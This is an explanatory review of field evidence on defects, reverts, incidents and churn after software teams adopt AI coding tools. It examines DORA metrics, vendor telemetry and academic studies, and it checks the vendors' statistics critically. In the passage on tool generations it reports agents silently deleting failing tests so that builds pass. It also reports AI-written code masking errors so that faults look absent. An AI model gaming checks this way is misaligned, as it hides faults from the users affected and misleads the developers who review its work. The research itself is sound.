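# Defect rates and delivery stability after teams adopt AI coding tools: the field evidence

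## How defects are caught, missed and counted

AI coding tools use a large language model to write, change or explain source code. A developer types a few characters or a request, and the tool supplies code to keep, edit or discard. Newer tools can carry out a whole task alone. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from Google Cloud's DORA research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and found that at least nine in ten relied on AI at work. *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* (2026), from DX, a firm that sells tools for measuring engineering teams, put adoption at about 93% in early 2026.

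To find out whether software fails more often after a team adopts AI coding tools, researchers and companies have counted bugs, reverted changes, rewritten code, failed deployments and production incidents, and measured time per task. A single mistake can show up in some of these measures but not others, depending largely on where it is found.

### The path of one change

A developer might add a box for discount codes to an online shop's checkout, by hand or with an AI tool, and make a mistake in the code that gives customers the discount twice if they reload the payment page.

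The first checks happen on the developer's own machine. The compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and the developer will probably try the new box once or twice. The mistake survives because the code is valid and the developer never reloads the page. The developer then commits the change, which saves it in the project's version history, and opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to add it to the team's shared code.

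Opening the PR starts automated tests, builds and code scans. These are part of continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD), which CD Foundation's *State of CI/CD Report* (2024) describes as practices for integrating changes often and releasing them reliably. Unit tests run one small piece of the code in isolation. As Google notes in a chapter on testing, the engineer who writes a unit test chooses its inputs, so it mostly catches problems somebody thought of beforehand. The unit test for the discount box tries a single order with a single code, and passes. An integration test, which runs several components together, would find the double discount if it included a page reload.

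When an AI tool writes the code and its tests, one misreading of the task can end up in both. In the survey for DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024), about 60% of respondents whose job included writing tests relied at least partly on AI to write them.

Scanners use static analysis, which means they look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Google's examples include constant expressions that overflow, tests that never run, and badly formed logging statements that would crash the program. Most warnings do not correspond to bugs, and the double discount triggers no warning because nothing about the code is unusual. Bugs of a kind that scanners can often detect also reach production. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* cites one that made widely used security software accept invalid certificates, and a date-formatting bug behind a large Twitter outage.

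Next, a colleague reviews the PR. Reviewers can consider questions that tests and scanners don't settle, such as whether the change does what the shop wanted or whether the tests check anything useful. A reviewer who once dealt with a refund dispute might well think of the reloaded page. Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, treats review as a queue. If developers write faster and the number of reviewers stays the same, changes wait longer as the reviewers approach their limit. Presumably some teams shorten the queue by reading less carefully.

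Once a reviewer approves, the team merges the PR into the shared code. Running the checks again at this point can expose a clash between two changes that each worked alone. Deployment then puts the merged code on the production systems that customers use, often with several other changes in the same release. A cautious team releases to a small share of customers first and watches the error counts. This catches crashes but misses the double discount, which leaves the servers looking healthy and is discovered three weeks later, when an accountant notices that money is missing.

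DORA counts a deployment as a failure only if it causes a problem in production. A change that checks catch before production counts as evidence that the process can detect errors, so a rise in failing tests after a team adopts AI tools does not by itself mean that users are getting worse software.

### What each measure counts

The testing profession's glossary, which the German testing company imbus reproduces, defines a defect as a flaw in a work product that makes it fail to meet its requirements or specifications. The double discount fits this definition, but it may not be counted in the statistics.

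| Measure | What it counts | Does the double discount count? |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped defect | A fault that passes every check before release and is present in the software users run | Yes, once somebody finds it |
| Incident | An event in production, such as an outage or a broken feature, that a team records and must respond to | If the team records it as one |
| Revert | A change that undoes an earlier merged change | Only if the team takes the discount box out again |
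| Code churn | Code that developers rewrite or delete soon after writing it | If three weeks is "soon" under the report's definition |
| Change failure rate | The share of deployments that cause a failure needing immediate repair, such as a rollback or urgent fix | Probably not, since nobody noticed at the time |
| Rework rate | The share of deployments that were unplanned and made to fix a problem users could see | The later repair does, if customers could see the problem |

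These measures can also count defects where there are none. A team may revert a sound change because the marketing department changed its mind, and a developer who tidies up last week's code produces churn even if the code had no defect. Churn is the most loosely defined of these terms. Reports use different time windows, so a churn figure is hard to interpret without its definition.

Escaped defects are closest to what users care about, but they are the hardest to count because every total leaves out the ones nobody has found. This also affects the usual measure of testing, the "defect detection percentage" in ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing*, because its denominator grows as more defects are found later.

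Most studies borrow DORA's measures, which fall into two groups. Delivery throughput is how fast and how often a team gets changes into production, measured by the lead time from commit to deployment, the frequency of deployments, and the time it takes to recover from a failed one. Delivery stability is how rarely releases fail or need rework, measured by the change failure rate and the rework rate. (DORA's 2025 report uses the opposite term, instability, so there a higher score is worse.) Lead time starts at the commit, so none of the five measures includes the hours spent writing the code, and time per task has to be studied separately.

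DORA's definitions have changed over time. According to Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, recovery time used to be a stability metric and included outages with outside causes, such as the loss of a data centre. In 2023 DORA restricted it to failures caused by a change, and in 2024 it added the rework rate. Stability scores from before 2024 therefore measure something somewhat different from recent ones. In Alenezi's view, the rework rate matters most for AI-written code because it picks up defects, such as the double discount, that reach production without causing an immediate failure.

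### Why the denominator matters

Suppose ten developers merge 100 PRs a month and 5 defects escape. After adopting an AI tool, they merge 180 PRs a month and 9 defects escape.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged PRs per month | 100 | 180 | +80% |
| Escaped defects per month | 5 | 9 | +80% |
| Escaped defects per developer | 0.5 | 0.9 | +80% |
| Escaped defects per PR | 5% | 5% | none |

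From the same data, one could accurately report that defects per developer had risen by 80% or, using defects per PR, that quality had not changed. Defects per PR is the right figure for judging whether the new code is worse than the old, provided the PRs are about as large as before. But the shop's customers are affected by the total number of faults, which has risen from five new ones a month to nine.

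DORA's two stability measures divide by the number of deployments, so they also depend on how many PRs go into each one. Say the team used to ship its 100 PRs in 50 deployments, and each of the five defects broke a different deployment, so the change failure rate was 10%. If it now ships 180 PRs in 60 larger deployments and nine of them fail, the rate rises to 15%, although an individual PR is no riskier than before. If it ships every PR separately, nine failures in 180 deployments halve the original rate to 5%, even though customers encounter 80% more defects. Alenezi notes that a ratio of this kind can improve simply because its denominator grew. Repairs also count as deployments, so shipping more fixes raises a team's deployment frequency.

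In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey recommends applying the metrics to one application at a time and warns against blending them across teams. Any industry-wide figure goes against that advice to some extent.

### Four kinds of evidence

Survey researchers ask many people how much they use AI and how their software is doing, then check whether the answers are correlated. Surveys can cover thousands of organisations whose records are closed to outsiders, but the answers are imprecise. In DORA's *Survey Questions* for 2024, respondents estimated "approximately what percentage" of changes degraded the service and rated their reliance on AI from "not at all" to "extensively". The reliance question covered the last three months and the rework question the last six, so some of the rework may have come before the AI use. Even a strong correlation would not show whether AI caused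 the failures, struggling teams turned to AI for help, or something else, such as rapid growth, led to both the failures and the AI use.

Before-and-after telemetry studies compare the same teams before and after they began using a tool. They rely on records that development systems log automatically, such as merges, deployments, reverts and incident tickets, rather than on opinion. The counts and dates are accurate, but the comparison mixes the tool's effect with that of anything else that changed in the same months, such as a reorganisation or a stricter rule for logging incidents. Much of this evidence comes from firms that sell measurement tools. Circei, who runs one of these firms, Waydev, tells readers in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (2026) to discount what vendors publish, including his own claims. DX reports that so few non-users remain that many companies compare daily and weekly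 users with monthly ones. These groups probably differ in more than their use of AI.

Difference-in-differences deals with part of this by adding a comparison group. If incidents rise from 10 to 14 a month in teams that adopt a tool, and from 10 to 12 in similar teams that do not, the estimate is (14 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 2 extra incidents a month, whereas a plain before-and-after comparison would give 4. The estimate assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the tool, which nobody can observe directly. This assumption fails if, for instance, managers gave the tool first to teams that were about to ship something large. Small samples are also a problem. Alenezi tried such methods on simulated teams and needed about 50 of them to detect the modelled effect on stability, so a finding of "no difference" from a dozen teams would be weak evidence that the tool had no effect.

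In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly assign who gets the tool or which tasks allow it. This is the best design for establishing cause because, with enough people or tasks, the groups differ systematically only in the treatment, so a difference in outcome can be attributed to it. Trials suit outcomes that appear quickly, such as time per task, but escaped defects may take months to surface. Outages are hard to attribute to either group because treated and untreated developers work on the same system. Trials are also expensive, so they are often small, and the tool may be obsolete by the time the results are out.

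### Three generations of tools

"AI coding tool" has meant at least three things, which affects every study design. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as the developer types, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion immediately. A chat assistant answers a plain-language request with code or an explanation, which the developer then applies to the project. An agent takes a task, reads the project, edits several files, runs the tests and can open the pull request itself.

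When a person first reads the code depends on the tool. A developer using autocomplete reads every few lines as they appear, but when an agent writes a change, the first person to read it may be the reviewer. An agent asked to make a failing build pass may also remove the test that exposed the fault instead of repairing the fault. Gene Kim, who wrote the foreword to DORA's 2025 report, lists silently deleted tests among the problems he has seen.

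In 2024 the tools in use were mainly chat and autocomplete. DORA found that 78.2% of respondents used chatbots and 72.9% used AI inside their code editor. Many developers had still not used agents by mid-2025. In an interview with Coelho (2026), in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, the journalist Jennifer Riggins recalled that 61% of developers in that year's DORA survey had never interacted with one. Agents spread in 2026. Jellyfish's *The State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026), another vendor's report, covers more than 130,000 developers and describes AI as having moved from coding assistant to team member. Riggins also quoted figures from the AI company Anthropic, which merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September. An AI laboratory is not a typical software team, but no study from 2024 observed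 a volume close to that.

Results from 2024 and much of 2025 are therefore mostly about code that developers helped write, and they may not apply to code written by agents. Circei reports that DORA is not running an annual survey in 2026, so DORA will not provide the missing evidence soon.

### Three views

People who have studied these figures disagree about how to interpret them. Some think delivered software has become less reliable since teams adopted AI tools, with more failed deployments and more faults reaching users. Others think AI-written code holds up about as well as code written by people once it has passed review and been merged. A third group thinks the effect depends on a team's delivery practices, so the same tool helps a team with good tests and small releases and harms one without them.

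## The view that delivered software has become less reliable

People who hold this view think that reviewers and testers now receive more and larger changes than they can examine properly, so faults that a careful reader would have caught reach users. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which supplies most of the recent numbers, adds that AI-written code is hard to review because it tends to look right. The names are sensible and the style matches the surrounding code, so a reviewer who skims it would approve it, and finding a logical error requires working out what the code should do.

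Nearly all of the evidence comes from companies that sell measurement tools, and these companies gain customers when managers worry about what AI is doing to their code.

### A 41% rise in bugs

A widely quoted figure from 2024 was a 41% rise in bugs among developers with access to GitHub Copilot, then mainly an autocomplete tool. It comes from *Can Generative AI Improve Developer Productivity?*, a short report by Uplevel, which analyses engineering data for large companies. Uplevel compared 351 developers who had access to Copilot with 434 who did not. The two groups had similar roles, working days and numbers of pull requests. Uplevel measured both from January to April 2023, before the first group got Copilot, and again in the same weeks of 2024 to avoid seasonal differences.

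The developers with Copilot merged about as many PRs as before, and the PRs were about as complex. Because the extra bugs did not seem to come from extra work, Uplevel suggested that Copilot might be lowering the quality of the code.

It is unclear which bugs Uplevel counted. The firm's press release, *Does GenAI Improve Software Developer Productivity?* (Lang, 2024), refers to bugs "within pull requests". IT Brew's *Why AI coding assistants might not help devs much* (2024) first describes them as bugs detected during review and later, paraphrasing Uplevel's analyst Matt Hoffman, as only those caught in production. Only bugs caught in production are escaped defects, and a rise in bugs detected during review could mean that reviewers had become more alert.

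Uplevel also gives the increase without the underlying rate, so it could mean a rise from 5 bugs per hundred PRs to 7, or from 20 to 28. The firm does not say whether it subtracted the change in the comparison group, as a difference-in-differences study would. It also knew only who had access to Copilot, so developers who ignored their licences counted as users, which would tend to hide part of any real effect. Hoffman told IT Brew that "it's obviously not a causal relationship". The 41% increase justified further study in 2024, but it is weak evidence about what users experienced then and weaker evidence about agents now.

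### Rewritten and duplicated code

Eight months before Uplevel's release, Harding and Kloster (2024) raised a similar concern in *Coding on Copilot*, based on changes to code. Their firm, GitClear, sells code-analysis tools. They classified 153 million changed lines of code from 2020 to 2023, drawn from customers' projects and popular open-source ones. They defined churn as the share of lines that developers push to a project's repository and then revert or substantially revise within two weeks. Churn rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 3.6% in 2021, 4.0% in 2022 and 5.5% in 2023.

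Harding and Kloster regarded churned lines as incomplete or mistaken work, and reasoned that more churn would mean more mistakes in production. They projected churn of 7.1% for 2024 and predicted that DORA's change failure rate would rise too. DORA's 2024 survey later linked greater use of AI with less stable delivery.

GitClear did not know which lines AI had written, though, so it could link churn to AI only indirectly. It compared yearly churn with rough estimates of how many developers used Copilot (none in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023) and found a correlation of 0.98. With so few yearly figures, anything else that grew slowly in 2022 and quickly in 2023 would have matched churn about as well. GitClear produced its projection for 2024 by asking an OpenAI model to extend the curve.

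Churn appears to have risen less than projected. GitClear's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025) reports that it rose by about half in three years, from 3.3% in 2022 to 5.1% in 2025. The 2025 figure is still below both the projection for 2024 and the earlier report's figure for 2023. The two reports also give different figures for 2022 (4.0% in the earlier one, 3.3% in the later one), so GitClear must have changed its data or its method. Both reports show churn rising, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

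The evidence on duplicated code is stronger. In the same 2025 data, copied and pasted lines grew from 9.6% of changes in 2022 to 16.9% in 2025, while moved lines fell from 20.6% to 6.9%. Developers usually move code when they reorganise it so that several parts of a program can share it. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) covers 211 million changed lines to the end of 2024. It reports four times as much cloned code and the first year in which copied lines outnumbered moved ones.

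Duplicated code makes defects harder to remove, though it is not itself a defect. If a shop's software calculates discounts in five places and a developer fixes a double-discount bug in one of them, customers can still get the double discount through the other four, even though the tests for the repaired copy will pass.

LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) describes a newer study by GitClear and GitKraken of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. Duplication, this time defined as runs of five or more repeated lines, was up 81% on the period before AI, and moved code was down 70%. The study also found 47% more error masking, meaning code that catches an error and continues without fixing its cause.

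Error masking bears most directly on escaped defects. Suppose the discount box asks another service whether a customer has already used a code, and that service is down. Ordinary code would probably fail, and a test or an alert would reveal the problem. Code that masks the error might treat the missing answer as "not used" and grant the discount, while the tests pass and the servers look healthy. William Harding, GitClear's chief executive, thinks AI tools write code this way because code that never raises an error is less likely to look defective. LeadDev gives no count of the resulting failures, so the 47% is a reason to expect more hidden faults but doesn't measure them. Harding also said that duplication had recently grown more slowly and that churn had risen "only somewhat".

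Most of these comparisons are between years, not between developers who use AI and developers who don't. GitClear has begun to fix this by collecting usage records from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. But its *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* raises the question of how much of the heaviest users' higher output is due to AI rather than to other differences between them and other developers. The same question applies to their churn.

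### What Faros found

Faros sells a platform that connects a company's coding tools, version control, tickets, deployment systems and incident records. Its first large report on AI, in July 2025, covered more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Faros' *Lab vs. Reality* reports that as AI adoption grew, bugs per developer rose 9%, review times rose 91% and the average pull request became 154% larger. The firm presented this mainly as a productivity puzzle, since developers were producing more without a matching improvement in delivery.

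The 2026 report is much more negative. It covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years, with the analysis dated March 2026. For each team, Faros calculated the percentage change in each measure between the two quarters with the lowest AI adoption and the two with the highest. Comparing each team with itself avoids comparing a bank with a start-up. But adoption mostly grew over time, so in practice this is a before-and-after comparison, and other changes over the same period could have affected the results.

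Faros also used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of values rather than their size, to test whether each measure tended to rise or fall with AI use. It published a measure only if at least six companies supplied data and the correlation was statistically significant. This rule screens out some noise, but it also removes any measure on which AI made no detectable difference. Change failure rate and recovery time do not appear among the findings, perhaps because their correlations were not significant or because too few customers record them.

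| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI adoption |
|---|---|
| Merged PRs per developer | +16.2% |
| Average PR size | +51.3% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| PRs merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per PR | +28.7% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% |
| Incidents per PR | +242.7% |
| Code churn (lines deleted divided by lines added, per quarter) | +861% |

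Faros accepts that developers got more done with AI tools, completing 66% more epics, which are large features that take several rounds of work. But it reports that PRs were also about 50% larger and spent more than five times as long in review, and that more of them skipped review altogether, probably because reviewers could not keep up. In the tenth of the dataset with deployment records, teams deployed 11.7% less often, so each release presumably carried more changes and could break in more ways. Faros concludes that adding reviewers would not fix the cause, and that companies should improve the code before it reaches review by giving AI tools better context and making them test their own work.

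Agents working independently opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in this dataset. The results therefore describe developers who use AI heavily, often in a mode where the tool edits files directly, but who still submit the work themselves. Faros expects far worse results if companies remove the developer from this process, though it has no data on this.

Faros also claims that organisations with disciplined delivery and high DORA scores saw the same decline as everyone else, and presents this as a direct contradiction of DORA's 2025 survey. It argues that surveys capture how productive developers feel, while telemetry captures what happens later. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but Faros does not publish separate results for strong and weak organisations, so readers cannot check how similar the declines were.

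Faros reported a 9% increase in bugs per developer in 2025 and a 54% increase in 2026, which it calls "a concerning acceleration". But in its note on method, Faros advises against comparing the two reports that closely, because they cover different customers and periods. Other measures moved the opposite way between the reports. The increase in PR size fell from 154% to 51%, and the increase in merged PRs per developer from 98% to 16%. If the bug figures are treated as a trend, these should be too, which would lead to the odd conclusion that AI's effect on output had nearly vanished.

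### Do the incident figures fit together?

Faros notes on its summary page that the 242.7% figure is a ratio, that one PR can be linked to several incidents, and that not every incident comes from the latest merge. This corrects the report, which describes the figure as a tripled probability of an incident. The figure has attracted attention because it implies that a merged change is more than three times as likely to cause trouble in production.

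There is a bigger problem, which simple division brings out. Monthly incidents rose 57.9%, so they were 1.579 times the earlier level. Incidents per PR were 3.427 times the earlier level. If both figures describe the same pool of teams, the number of merged PRs must have changed by a factor of

1.579 ÷ 3.427 = 0.46,

which is a fall of 54%. Yet merged PRs per developer rose 16.2%. The two could both be true only if the number of developers had fallen by about 60%, and Faros mentions nothing of the kind.

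The bug figures are fairly consistent by the same check. If bugs per developer rose 54% and PRs per developer rose 16.2%, bugs per PR should have risen about 33% (1.54 ÷ 1.162 = 1.33). Faros reports 28.7%, which is close enough, so only the incident figures are inconsistent.

One possible cause is the way Faros combined the teams' results. Faros says it calculated a percentage change for each team, but not whether it took the mean or median of those changes, or whether it gave large teams more weight. An average of the teams' percentage changes can differ greatly from the change for all teams combined.

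| | Merged PRs | Incidents | Incidents per PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100 → 20 (−80%) | 10 → 12 (+20%) | 0.10 → 0.60 (+500%) |
| Team B | 100 → 220 (+120%) | 10 → 20 (+100%) | 0.10 → 0.09 (−9%) |
| Average of the two percentages | +20% | +60% | +245% |
| Both teams together | 200 → 240 (+20%) | 20 → 32 (+60%) | 0.10 → 0.13 (+33%) |

The averages in the third row are close to what Faros published, although incidents per PR rose by only a third across the two teams combined. Nearly all of the 245% comes from Team A, which almost stopped merging code, perhaps because its developers moved to another project while the old software kept breaking.

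The measures may also cover different companies. A company that records incidents may not link them to PRs, and a measure needs data from only six companies to qualify. Faros does not disclose how many companies or teams each number is based on, so the cause remains unknown.

If the number of developers stayed the same, the figures for monthly incidents and merged PRs imply about 36% more incidents per PR (1.579 ÷ 1.162). This is a rough estimate, but it fits the rest of the report much better than 242.7% does, and it is close to the rise in bugs per PR. It would still be bad for users, since Faros reports that monthly incidents rose by more than half.

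Larger PRs may explain some of the increase in bugs and incidents. If developers merge 16.2% more PRs and each is 51.3% larger, they change about 76% more lines (1.162 × 1.513 = 1.76). Bugs rose by 54% and incidents by 58%, so both would have fallen slightly per changed line. This calculation multiplies averages that may come from different teams, so it doesn't show that AI-written code is better. But Faros' numbers are compatible with code of roughly constant quality being produced in much greater quantities. Faros leaves it to a future edition to determine whether larger PRs account for most of the deterioration.

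Changes in record-keeping may also have contributed. The number of completed tasks with a linked PR more than tripled per team, a far bigger rise than in PRs themselves. Faros takes this as a sign that AI speeds up coding more than other work. Teams may also have become more careful about linking PRs to tickets, and a team that does so will probably log more of its bugs and incidents too. The share of completed tickets that teams later reopened, a measure that partly avoids this problem, rose by 12.6%. This also suggests a decline in reliability, but a much smaller one than the other figures do.

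### The 861% rise in churn

Faros and GitClear define "churn" differently. GitClear counts lines that developers revise within two weeks of pushing them. Faros divides the lines deleted from merged code in a quarter by the lines added in the same quarter, regardless of how old the deleted lines are. Removing a ten-year-old payment module therefore counts as churn under Faros's definition but not GitClear's.

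A rise of 861% means that the ratio of deleted to added lines became 9.6 times as high. Any team that used to delete more than about 10.4 lines for every 100 it added would now be deleting more code than it wrote. GitClear's data suggest that ordinary projects start well above that level. In 2022, deleted lines made up 19.9% of changes and added lines 40.9%, or about 49 deletions per 100 additions. A 9.6-fold increase would bring that to around 470, and most projects would soon have no code left. In GitClear's figures for 2025, the ratio was still about 49 to 100.

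The two firms classify lines differently and have different customers, so their ratios need not match exactly. Even so, an increase of 861% cannot plausibly describe a typical team. A few teams that once deleted almost no code could produce that figure. A team that went from 1 to 50 deletions per 100 additions would contribute an increase of 4,900%. Faros excluded outliers but does not explain how it identified them.

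The 861% is very weak evidence about faults reaching users, because Faros considers three explanations for the deletions consistent with its data. Developers may be accepting AI code too quickly and then replacing it, clearing out old systems that were previously too expensive to change, or returning sooner to code they never liked. GitClear's recent work is some evidence against the second explanation, since LeadDev reports that changes to code untouched for more than a year had fallen 74% since 2023. But GitClear studied a different sample, and a company with an ambitious clean-up project could easily be an exception.

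### Outages that leaders blame on AI

Other evidence on whether production has become less reliable comes from the people responsible for it. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report from October suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages as a result of AI code.

Technology leaders usually hear about outages, so their answers provide some evidence. If the share is about right, few organisations have escaped the problem. But the share is a poor measure of how often AI code fails, because an organisation with one outage counts the same as one with fifty. Suppose a company deploys AI-written code 500 times a year and one deployment in 300 causes an outage. Even at that low rate, the chance of at least one outage during the year is 1 − (299/300)^500, or about 81%, so about four in five such companies would truthfully answer yes.

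The share also needs a comparison, since almost all of the same leaders would presumably agree that code written by people had caused an outage at some point. Blame is also hard to assign when a developer has edited the AI's suggestion, a colleague has approved it and a configuration error has made things worse. The wording of the question makes a large difference, since "contributed to" covers more outages than "caused", and "ever" covers more than "in the past six months". Many of these surveys come from firms that benefit from a high number because they sell testing or monitoring tools. An outage survey would be much more useful if it asked for the number of outages and deployments, with and without AI code, over a fixed period.

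### Signs of change during 2026

Faros' analysis stops in March 2026, and conditions have changed since. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes teams struggling with oversized changes and broken builds at the start of the year. The newsletter comes from CircleCI, which sells tools for automated builds and tests. In its data from more than 22 million automated workflows, the success rate on main branches (the shared versions of the code) had recovered from a five-year low by August. Teams were running more checks and repairing broken main branches sooner.

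This weakens the claim that things get steadily worse as AI use deepens, at least for faults that automated checks can detect. It is weaker evidence about the faults those checks miss. A higher success rate might mean the code has improved, or that AI tools have got better at producing code that passes the checks, and the double discount would pass in either case.

In a newer report, Faros puts the rise in restarted tasks per developer at 66.7%, compared with 13.8% in *The Acceleration Whiplash*. A restarted task is one that goes back to "in progress" after reaching a later stage, such as review or testing. Faros emphasises the cost, since a company pays for both the wrong output and the correction, and in September 2026 it began selling a product for managing that kind of spending. Many restarts happen because a reviewer or tester has caught a problem before release, so the rise does not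 establish that more faults are reaching users.

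## The view that merged AI code holds up about as well as human code

AI tools write a lot of code that shouldn't ship, but teams can reject it. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests written mainly by AI agents. Maintainers merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% without merging and had not yet decided on the rest. People who are relaxed about AI and reliability argue that only merged code reaches users, and that this code has held up about as well as code written by people. Most of their evidence comes from universities, which don't sell measurement tools.

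### Doubling output at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged PRs per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Over that period, the share of PRs that the company labelled as created by AI rose from almost zero to about 90%, so the results are more relevant to agents than almost any from 2024 or early 2025.

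The company met its target of doubling output, with the average active developer opening 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that growth might have happened without AI, so He et al. used a difference-in-differences design that compared developers with coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The median PR also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller PRs.

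The share of PRs that were reverts fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if the extra code had been much worse. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the estimates imply that each developer produced 1.4 times as many reverts as before but 1.8 times as many PRs, or about a fifth fewer reverts per PR (1.4 ÷ 1.8 = 0.78).

For each PR merged after the announcement, He and colleagues also checked whether its author opened a bug-fix PR in the same repository within seven days. Authors did so about five percentage points more often after an AI-labelled PR than after other PRs. But they were also about five points more likely to open a PR for a new feature, which a defect in the earlier change should not cause, so they were apparently busier in general. The increases in fixes and features differed by 0.3 points over seven days and 0.6 points over fourteen, both well within what chance would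 produce.

This test is crude because nearly half of all PRs were followed within a week by a bug fix from the same author, presumably for an unrelated bug in most cases. The researchers did not know which files each fix touched, and they did not count fixes by the author's colleagues. A gap of 0.3 points with a p-value of 0.78 also implies a margin of error of roughly two points either way, so the test could have missed one or two extra fixes per hundred PRs. He and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

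In the paper's table of quality measures, the row "P(is a revert)" is 6.7 percentage points lower for AI-labelled PRs than for other PRs after the announcement. This row measures how often a PR is itself a revert, not how often teams later reverted the PR. Developers seldom need AI to make a revert, since GitHub has a button that creates one. The paper's revert figures do not directly compare AI-written changes with other changes, because He and colleagues did not trace which individual PRs teams later undid.

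### Signs of trouble in the same records

Bug-fix PRs grew faster than any other kind. By April 2026, each developer was opening an estimated 2.6 times as many bug-fix PRs as before, compared with 1.8 times as many PRs overall. If the early 2025 averages grew at those rates, bug fixes would rise from about 14% of PRs to about 20%.

The researchers sorted PRs by title and branch name and had no access to the company's bug tracker, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. Part of the increase may come from the sorting, because AI tools write more regular titles, which makes their PRs easier to classify. But among PRs with a recognisable title, the AI-labelled ones were still eight percentage points more likely to be bug fixes.

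Quick repairs might also explain why reverts did not rise as fast as output. If an agent can correct a faulty change in a few minutes, a developer has less reason to revert it. The shop with the double discount would probably keep its discount box and merge a small fix for page reloads, which would count as a bug fix, not a revert. Nobody has tested this explanation at the company. If it is correct, the falling share of reverts reflects how the teams repaired code more than how often the code broke.

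Reviewers also had more to read, because the number of PRs grew 3.1 times over the early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of PRs that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These numbers could support this view, since reverts per PR did not rise even though people were checking less. Perhaps the AI reviewers catch much of what people used to catch. But people who read less of the code also find fewer reasons to revert it, so some defects may go unnoticed until a customer reports them.

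He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop but do not rule out less visible problems. They acknowledge that their measures miss incidents, maintainability problems and many defects. Faros, which had incident records from its customers, reported a large rise in incidents. The company in the study was also unusually well placed, with no limit on spending on AI tools and a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, so the study is a weak guide to what happens when developers use AI tools to rework an old system.

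### Reverts in open-source projects

In public projects, researchers can follow individual changes after the merge. Much of this work uses AIDev, a collection of GitHub PRs that records which AI agent opened each one. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged PRs, drawn from December 2024 to July 2025, for 90 days each.

| Author of the PR | Merged PRs followed | Reverted within 90 days | Odds compared with human PRs (95% interval) |
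|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3,035 | 11.5% | 1 |
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) |

Codex's revert rate was about half the human rate, Devin's was somewhat higher than the human rate, and the other three agents' rates were close to it. Codex supplied about three quarters of the agent PRs, so it largely determines any combined figure. The five agents together have a revert rate of about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but without Codex the rate is about 13.0%, slightly above it. Kraishan reasonably concludes that "AI-generated code" should not be treated as a single category.

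Differences between projects may make the Codex result look better than it is. The human PRs came from 810 repositories where agents were also active. Agents opened 9,750 PRs in those repositories, but the comparison includes 17,756 from Codex alone, so at least 8,000 of the Codex PRs came from other projects. Some of those projects may rarely revert anything, regardless of who wrote the code.

Kraishan also detected reverts indirectly, by searching later commits to a PR's most-changed file for messages that indicated a revert. As described, this method could count a revert of someone else's change to the same file, which may partly explain why the human rate is as high as 11.5%. It also misses cases where maintainers rewrite bad code without calling it a revert.

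On most of the other measures, the agents did better than humans or about the same. Kraishan scanned the added code for patterns that suggest a security weakness, such as a password written into the program. At least one such pattern appeared in 2.9% of agent PRs and 4.6% of human PRs. Claude Code's rate was higher than the human rate, at 9.5%, but its typical PR was also more than nine times as long as a human one, which left more room for such patterns.

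### Repairs and traced bugs

If teams often repair faulty changes instead of reverting them, repairs are a better measure than reverts. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) counted repairs in the more popular projects in AIDev. They searched for later PRs that made a fix in the same files within 30 days. They then used a language model to classify whether each one repaired the earlier change, and checked samples of the results by hand.

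Over the same months, 3.68% of merged agent PRs needed a repair of this kind, against 2.34% of merged human PRs. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent PRs (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). This counts against the view that AI code holds up equally well, especially as it comes from the same collection of PRs as the revert figures.

The results for Codex suggest how both findings could be true. Its changes had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study but the highest repair rate of the five agents in this study, at 5.5%, although the agents' individual rates cover somewhat different periods. Both results would make sense if maintainers tend to fix Codex's mistakes and keep the rest of the change. Across all five agents, the agent that wrote the original change also opened about 70% of the repairs.

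The difference is still small in absolute terms, about 13 extra repairs per thousand merged PRs. A gap of that size would fall within the margin of error of the follow-up test at the company with the doubling target, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Working habits may explain some of the difference. A developer working with an agent may merge a rough version and correct it in a second PR, whereas someone writing by hand might have made the same correction before merging the first.

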